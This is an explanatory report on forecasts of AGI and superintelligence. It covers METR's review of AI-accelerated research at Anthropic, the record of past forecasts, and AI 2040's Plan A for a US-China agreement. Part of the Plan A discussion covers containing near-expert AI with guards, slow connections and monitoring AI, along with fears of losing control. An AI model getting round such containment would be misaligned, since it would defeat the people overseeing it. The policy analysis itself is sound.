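Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also question how well METR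 can scrutinize a company whose cooperation it needs.

Anthropic had been more cautious in the report it published in August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to describe a number close to two, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold of this kind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning line, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

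### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

AI progress becomes self-sustaining only if each improvement in AI raises the pace again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. A company that improves its models twice as fast as before may not have reached that point, because the speed-up at one moment shows only how much AI is contributing then. Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI improvements to further progress was still too weak for that.

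The METR assessment offers ambiguous evidence about the bottleneck. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff with access to the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The company as a whole sped up only about twofold. If the staff were right, most of their extra effort did not speed up the company's research, as the objection about experiments predicts. In the formula used above, an elasticity of 0.5 would turn a twelvefold increase in labour into 1.8 times as much research. But an elasticity of 1 would give 1.7 times as much from a threefold increase, and staff could easily mistake a threefold gain for a twelvefold one. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, reviewing an earlier risk report from Anthropic, METR (2026) had also warned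 that it is hard to get accurate answers from such surveys.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its researchers had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the project.

The report still changed some forecasts considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to imply that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Every member of the team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers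 in the world and no AI.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would be superintelligence by the looser definition, and it would come months after AGI, whereas the surveys allow decades. Part of the support for this forecast comes from a simple model by Davidson, in which superintelligence arrives in around a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. The model assumes this disputed condition, so it can't be evidence for it. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

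Their simpler methods don't need strong feedback. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. Both are forecasts of when AI can do AI research, which is only the start of the fast step. People who take METR's report seriously disagree even about that earlier milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of full automation of AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

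Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Naam finds that AI's performance on real research tasks lags far behind its benchmark results. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published comparable figures. His findings and METR's could both be correct if models are improving faster on tasks with clear answers but remain unreliable at the longer, messier work that makes up much of research.

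Several of the people closest to AI research nevertheless expect AI to do much more of it by 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year, though this is a target rather than a forecast. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others published a paper on the pace of AI progress. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

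Suppose AI takes over AI research in March 2028, superintelligence requires ten more doublings of software quality, and the first doubling takes six months. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2030 if *r* is 1.5, in 2033 if *r* is 1, and around the end of 2054 if *r* is 0.7. Weak enough feedback could therefore delay superintelligence past 2050 even if AI research is automated that early. If automation came in 2040 instead, superintelligence would still arrive by 2045 with an *r* of 1.

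## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Nearly all the forecasts of AGI and superintelligence described so far are for future years, so nobody can score them yet. Many older forecasts have turned out to be wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That year the statistician I. J. Good thought that someone would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century.

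In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put its arrival roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts' and to those that had already failed. The latest AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2042, fits this pattern, since it was 18 years away when respondents gave it. However, AI Impacts' date has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, whereas it would have moved later if respondents had always put HLMI about 20 years away.

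### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of AI's performance on particular tests can be checked much sooner. The 169 superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the first 38 to be resolved. On four of those 38 questions, AI did better than most participants had expected. The table shows how likely they had thought each of these four results was.

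| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, because a better language model tends to do better on every test, so it is fairer to count them as one big surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures.

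The forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither the individuals in these groups nor their pooled forecasts did better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. This supports extrapolating trends such as METR's, but only over a few years. Many of the questions were also easy to forecast with the formula because the quantities changed slowly.

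Forecasters who already expected AGI to arrive soon were more accurate about 2025. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through X and its own newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. They were fairly junior, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were close on several tests but much too low for cybersecurity and revenue.

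Todd's October 2026 comparison found that superforecasters and researchers had underestimated AI progress. He also scored his own forecasts and those of company leaders. The leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table combines AI Digest's results with forecasts that Todd and others made for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (LEAP).

| Measure and date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
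|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is expert level), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | 40% | 40.7% |
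| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% a year early |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

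Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, yet in August 2025 he expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI Digest's forecasters had expected for the end of 2025. His forecast was low partly because he doubted that the fast progress of 2024 would last. He had also assumed that after a rise from 2% to 4%, the natural next step was from 10% to 12%, when the better guess was another doubling, from 10% to 20%.

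SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in the table on which forecasters were clearly too optimistic, and flaws in it may explain why. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the full set, had tests that reject correct solutions. That would make roughly 84% the highest score a model could fairly earn.

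The error on revenue came partly from an outdated starting figure. AI Digest gave forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion, but the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Tripling the correct figure would still have given too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

### Mathematics

Researchers were furthest off on mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven prize problems. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI claims to have proved that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can develop such a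 breakdown in finite time. That would settle two of the four versions of the problem posed by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours.

OpenAI published the proof with a check in Lean, software that tests every step of an argument written as code. Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). In October Todd still said the result had not been formally validated, and thought validation could take several years.

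On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, developed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and another of the seven problems. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people must check that this statement is the real hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had yet said they had done so. However, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November, after independent tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to the standard version in Lean's mathematical library. The Riemann proof is therefore the better checked of the two,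 although no one fully understands it yet. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier-Stokes result, with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and the pair had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

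If either of the better-checked proofs is correct, AI reached the milestone about 28 years before the researchers' median date. A person can give even odds by 2054 and still see a small chance of success within two years, so the gap alone doesn't show how wrong the researchers were. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and he calls his forecast "woefully off". LEAP's forecast of 60% by 2040 was closer. Its question also counted substantial help from AI, which fits the Riemann proof better because Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then supplied key steps that he had not mastered.

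The Navier-Stokes case is also not a clear example of a machine working alone. Mathematicians had been getting closer to a solution, and specialists expected it to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before it was public, but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

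A fair score would cover all of the many milestones AI Impacts asks about, but people also tend to quote the survey's worst miss. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave several milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2028, including an AI system that builds a payment-processing website from scratch. Those forecasts can soon be checked. Even so, the mathematics forecast is hard to attribute to bad luck, because the tournament's forecasters had made the same kind of mistake about the Olympiad.

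### AI 2027, graded by its own team

The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. It first estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later 75%, and most recently 70% to 90%. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

The scenario puts superintelligence about 32 months after its publication in April 2025. If events kept to the same fraction of its pace throughout, superintelligence would arrive at these dates:

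| Share of the scenario's pace | Superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 65% | spring 2029 |
| 75% | autumn 2028 |
| 90% | spring 2028 |

Events so far can't show whether the pace will hold, because they test only the part of the scenario in which AI improves steadily. Most of the major changes it describes in 2027 come from AI taking over AI research, and a forecast that was exactly right about 2025 and 2026 could still be wrong about that.

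The group also graded itself, so it chose the measures and how much each one counted. These choices matter because the scenario was too slow in some respects and too fast in others. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Naam finds that the scenario was far too optimistic about the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. A grader who gave more weight to real tasks than to benchmarks and revenue would give the scenario a lower mark.

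### Forecasts that were too early

Some company leaders, by contrast, have predicted progress too early. In 2024 Elon Musk forecast AI "smarter than the smartest human" within two years. Those two years have passed, and AI can now do mathematics that the best mathematicians could not, but it still does worse than humans at work that calls for judgement. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the software industry.

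Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it will probably take six to 18. If the same rule held for longer forecasts, Sam Altman's two years to superintelligence, counted from February 2026, would become a date between 2028 and 2032. But the rule is based on near-term predictions, and Musk's missed forecast shows that leaders' longer-term forecasts of general intelligence may be less accurate.

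Forecasts of AI's effects on work have a mixed record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. Software has improved at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists. Most forecasters whom Todd reviewed correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that predictions of rapid improvement in AI have been correct, but says this makes the lack of economic disruption harder to explain.

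Open Philanthropy had earlier found the same pattern in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI Digest's forecasters also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. They expected 2%, but only about 0.6% did.

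Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue, but this is consistent with this record because these companies can grow several times faster than expected without visibly changing the economy. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is only about a third of a percent of US output.

Forecasts of small economic effects have been accurate, but that isn't evidence that AGI will come late. Todd thought AGI by 2030 quite possible and still wrote that most of the economy would probably continue "pretty much as normal for a while". In *AI 2027*, AI companies automate their own research before most other work. People who expect AGI early and people who expect it late predict different economic effects only once AI can do much more of the economy's work.

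### From test scores to AGI dates

One could try to correct the AGI dates by the size of the benchmark errors. In August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030. They reached 94% after 13 months, four to five times as fast as he had forecast. Dividing the 24 years between 2026 and the expert panel's median date of 2050 by the same factor would put AGI in 2031 or 2032.

Past underestimates of benchmark scores justify earlier AGI forecasts only if the obstacles to AGI are like the obstacles to a high score on FrontierMath, where a program can mark the answers. Definitions of AGI also require breadth, reliability and usually low cost, and forecasters may have judged those correctly even though they underestimated benchmark scores. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could still struggle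 to plan a wedding when they can solve the hardest problems in mathematics.

In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the disagreement about AGI is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards it. According to Epoch AI, this was the main difference between Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expected it to take decades. If both expect the same scores, the results can't show which of them is right about AGI.

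Direct measurements of breadth are rarer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on AI's performance at over 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to just over 70% in the summer of 2025. Over the same 15 months, the length of software task that AI could complete, as measured by METR's time horizon, doubled about five times, a roughly thirtyfold increase.

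That gain still counts against the view that AI improves only at mathematics and code. Mertens and colleagues found broad, steady improvement and few sudden jumps in narrow fields. If the trend continues, they expect AI to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. The forecast is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", which is far below the standard in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. That definition also limits cost. OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on its Navier-Stokes proof, which may be a good price for a famous theorem but is little guide to the cost of everyday work.

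A good short-term record also does not show whose forecasts about 2050 to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Hadshar points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-term political and economic questions. There is little evidence that their skill extends to technical subjects or distant dates. The AI experts did better at forecasting the AI tests, but only five to nine of them answered the tournament's main questions about AGI and advanced AI.

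Some long-range answers were logically inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. For AI experts, the figures were 15% and 5%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the later figure should be at least as high. The 2070 question described such growth as "transformative AI" and the 2100 question did not, which may have changed the answers. If a label can affect forecasters this much, they probably don't have precise views about the decade in which AGI will arrive.

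The tournament's first direct test on AGI comes in 2030, when the institute will check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. Otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so another four years without AGI would provide almost no evidence about which group to believe.

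## Policy plans that assume AGI by about 2030

Planners set deadlines by counting back from an assumed arrival date, so the deadlines shift if that date changes. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the start of 2030, work on inspection equipment that takes two years to build must begin by the start of 2028, and treaty talks that last a year must open by the start of 2029.

People who write dated plans argue that some safeguards take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of AGI will have too little time left. Planners who set dates also have to check that their steps fit together. But the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the most detailed dated plan, recommended removing all the years from it because he thought readers would focus on them and ignore the proposals. The blogger Zvi replies in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that critics would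 then have dismissed the plan for having no dates.

### From a treaty to superintelligence

The plan they disagreed about is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. According to the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments do not act decisively, and in 2040 if they do. The 2030 date comes from the group's forecasts. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo, gives his median date for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. He based it mainly on METR's time horizons and the growth of AI companies' revenue.

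Plan A is a recommendation written as a story. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders in the story make only good choices, while other governments behave as the authors think they would. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president pursues a deal with China. China agrees because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind and would gain from an agreement that keeps the two countries level. Both countries declare their data centres, and the world stops training new models while negotiators work out the rules.

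Because the two governments don't trust each other, they track AI chips. Only a few companies design the chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to its buyer. Using sales records and the sheer size of the data centres, inspectors could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where monitoring equipment shows each side what the other is doing. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one to two years to get ready. The first batch would cost a few billion dollars, and the equipment would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

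From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models, up to a capability limit that the two countries raise together. Companies publish their research methods but not their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The governments also cap economic growth at 100% a year, because unequal growth could start another arms race. If two economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

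In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit on AI capability, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, slow network connections and other AI systems keep these models inside their data centres, so people don't have to trust them fully. Huge numbers of the models work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the problem is solved, they give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to decide everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

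Alexander says superintelligence follows so quickly in the scenario only for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure it is safe. Kokotajlo would also continue the halt for as long as alignment remained unsolved.

### Why the plan does not wait longer

The authors expect the agreement to fail eventually. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country could also keep the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project, but the authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

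The agreement also becomes harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improve. A model that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only university equipment, and inspectors could not find every machine of that size. Alexander also argues, outside the main text, that the longer people delay AI, the longer they face nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers without its help.

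Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that AI 2040's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. A constant annual risk would be about 6%, or 28% over five years and 73% over twenty. The real risk may fall with time. In the scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, agreements become more stable once lie detection works well on people, because anyone planning to cheat needs an excuse for refusing the test.

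*AI 2040* also treats the opposite approach, a complete halt, as a serious option, called "Plan S". According to the advice quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*, Plan S is better if the agreement is stable and more capable AI would do little for safety research or would add more danger than help. Plan A is better if the agreement is fragile and more capable AI would be both safe and useful. The choice therefore depends on how long a treaty can last and how hard alignment is, and no forecast of AGI can settle either question.

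### The odds of an agreement

The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. They give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview. Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan happens. He told Axios' *First look* that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

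Friedman thinks a shared fear would not be enough to make both sides accept the plan's bargain. China would gain access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal preserved the American lead instead, Beijing would regard it as containment. He also doubts that an alarmed president could carry out the plan, since private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending and the Senate has to consent to treaties. In the authors' own assessment of verification, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track, yet in the story near-total chip accounting is in place within about three years.

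Another critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan explains how each country could destroy the other's computing power but not how they would settle an ordinary dispute. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until China gives way. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and thought that even a loosely organised deal would improve on the present race.

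The same critic puts the American lead in AI at only about eight months and doubts that China will feel desperate enough to accept such an invasive agreement. The author concedes that China would have little reason to sign if it catches up or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

Zvi answers the political objections with examples of policies that looked impossible until a crisis came, such as lockdowns and trillions of dollars in cash payments during the Covid pandemic. These examples support the claim that governments can act drastically at short notice. They support Plan A as a whole less well, because a government could impose a lockdown without a rival's consent and without letting the rival inspect its most valuable industry.

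### Cheaper algorithms and more chips

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs many chips. A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that researchers could discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that Plan A would require them to publish it. The reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge. The project replied that this would damage public debate about AI's risks, but that it was open to restrictions if the political will appeared.

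Defenders of the plan have answered that it does try to slow research on algorithms, and that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. A comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden improvements in design that work with little computing power have been rare. The team had hoped that compulsory publication would itself discourage companies from investing in new algorithms. Romeo Dean, a team member, has since accepted on a podcast that regulators will have to do most of the slowing.

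Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level every year. A secret project with 1.5% of the world's original chips could then, in just under four years, do as much as all those chips could at the start. If regulators halved the pace of progress, that would take nearly eight years, still less than the decade the plan depends on. One critic of the plan doubts that regulators could do better than halve it. However, the project's chips would also wear out, perhaps after five years, and it might not keep up with the best algorithms.

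Tom Davidson raises the opposite problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan restrains software while the world keeps building data centres, so computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take this long:

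| Agreement fails in | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

The plan would make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its own in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, each within reach of its rival's forces, and the chips would stop working without regular permission from the other country. Davidson doubts that either country would use this power. Fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, but here it would keep a country from punishing a cheat, because that country would lose its own data centres in return, and eventually factories and robots as well.

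Davidson leans towards doing the reverse of Plan A at first, by freezing chip production and data centre construction and letting software improve slowly. Governments could later allow more chips, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that companies had already paid for. He admits that software progress leaks more easily to secret projects and may produce models whose reasoning people can't read, and he isn't sure which approach is safer.

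### Shorter plans with similar dates

Other plans that assume a date around 2030 are much less detailed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the timeline as highly uncertain but AGI by 2030 as plausible, so it favors safety measures that a company can put in place quickly. A report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, puts the arrival of AGI between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and recommends commissioning an AGI preparedness report. Vladimír Šucha's policy brief for the European University Institute covers the years 2025 to 2030. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, has proposed a UN convention on AGI.

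| Plan | Assumed date | Source of the date | First action | Last step | Year or state of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes | The group's own forecasts | US-China agreement, 2029 | Superintelligence, 2040 | The election fixes the start; the later steps have years in the story but depend on safety |
| Google DeepMind | AGI plausible by 2030 | Its researchers' judgement | Safety measures that companies can add quickly | None fixed | Mostly the state of the models; the year only affects which measures come first |
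| RAND Europe and Centre for Future Generations | AGI in 2030 to 2040, or earlier | The report's own range | Commission a preparedness report | Act on its findings | The year makes the first action urgent; later steps have no date |
| Millennium Project | AGI around 2030 | Experts the project consulted | Negotiate a UN convention | Convention in force | The year makes talks urgent; ratification depends on governments |

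The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows that a plan can use the year 2030 without assuming AGI by then. It describes several ways AI might have developed by that year, including some in which progress has slowed considerably, to help policymakers prepare for more than one outcome.

### If AGI arrives in 2028

If AGI arrived in the middle of 2028, Plan A's agreement would still be a campaign promise, because the new president takes office in January 2029. The delay might not matter if superintelligence came many years after AGI, but if it came one year later, in mid-2029, inspectors would probably not have installed their equipment yet.

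By Kokotajlo's own median estimate, AI has an even chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, before that president takes office. The agreement is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion driven by automated research, so on that timeline it could easily come too late.

The jointly raised ceiling would help little in this case, since AI would already be near the level where the ceiling is meant to stop. Governments would have to go straight to the halt. Chip accounting would still work, because most chips would be in large data centres, but only if engineers had the monitoring equipment ready. Work on that equipment therefore has to start before anyone signs an agreement.

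Some of the group's smaller proposals could take effect sooner. Kokotajlo suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, which would leave 20% for research and development. He also wants governments to track chips, protect whistleblowers and build their own AI expertise. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, which would remove the need to wait for a treaty. He expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

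Google DeepMind's approach would do best if AGI came early, because it favours measures that companies can apply to their current models. It would still fail if those measures were too weak for AGI, and having them ready on time doesn't show that they are strong enough. The preparedness report could be finished by 2028 if Europe commissioned it at once, but laws based on it probably could not be in force by then, since the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. Anything that Šucha's brief leaves for 2029 or 2030 would also come too late if AGI arrived in 2028.

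A UN convention would almost certainly come too late if AGI arrives by about 2030. The UN's framework convention on climate change entered into force in 1994, about three years after talks opened in early 1991, and it had no inspectors. At the same speed, an AGI convention would enter into force in 2030 if talks opened in early 2027.

### If AGI arrives in 2045

At the constant rate of failure used above, an agreement signed in 2029 would have about a one in three chance of lasting the 16 years to 2045. The agreement most likely to collapse before AGI arrived would also have imposed burdens for years, including a halt to training, foreign inspectors in data centres and government access to much of what people ask AI systems to do.

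Governments might never sign the agreement. In the story, the United States acts because a series of scares convinces officials that they are losing control, and there should be fewer scares if AI progresses more slowly. This makes Plan A somewhat safer than its schedule suggests. But an AI system could be good enough at hacking to frighten governments badly 15 years before any system met a demanding definition of AGI, so alarm in the late 2020s would be poor evidence that AGI was close.

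| Step of Plan A | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement, 2029 | Late, but useful if superintelligence takes several more years | 16 years early, and probably over before AGI arrives |
| Chip accounting and verification | Pays if the equipment is ready | Pays at first; cheaper algorithms may weaken it by 2045 |
| Rising ceiling, early 2030s | Little room left below the halt | Delays useful products if it is set too low, and does nothing otherwise |
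| Halt near top-human level, mid-2030s | Needed several years sooner | No AI to halt |
| Payments to citizens, from 2033 | May come after many people have lost their jobs | Too expensive at the planned size |
| Handover to AI and superintelligence, 2040 | Possible if alignment is solved | Cannot happen on schedule |

The plan's payments depend heavily on AI arriving on schedule. In the story, the United States pays every citizen $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, out of an economy that AI and robots have made vastly larger. Only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037. In an economy of today's size, the first payment would cost about $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of GDP. A government could avoid this problem by tying the payments to actual growth, and the plan comes close to this by linking them to computing power.

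Alexander says that if AI will bring only modest innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan doesn't matter. But one of Astral Codex Ten's readers pointed out that the plan would matter a great deal if governments had carried it out, because it would have delayed those innovations for no benefit. Zvi, who thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, agrees that Plan A would be a "very large mistake" if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. *A short summary of AI 2040* is otherwise enthusiastic but says there should have been more about what happens if AI improves more slowly than expected.

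The less demanding parts of the plan would be useful even if AI systems were powerful but limited. These parts are officials who understand AI, records of where chips are, and protection for whistleblowers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is so unsure how fast AI will improve that he prefers to work on defences that help whether progress is fast or slow, such as secure hardware, provably correct software, and protection against pandemics. Zvi considers these defences worthwhile but nowhere near enough if superintelligence does arrive.

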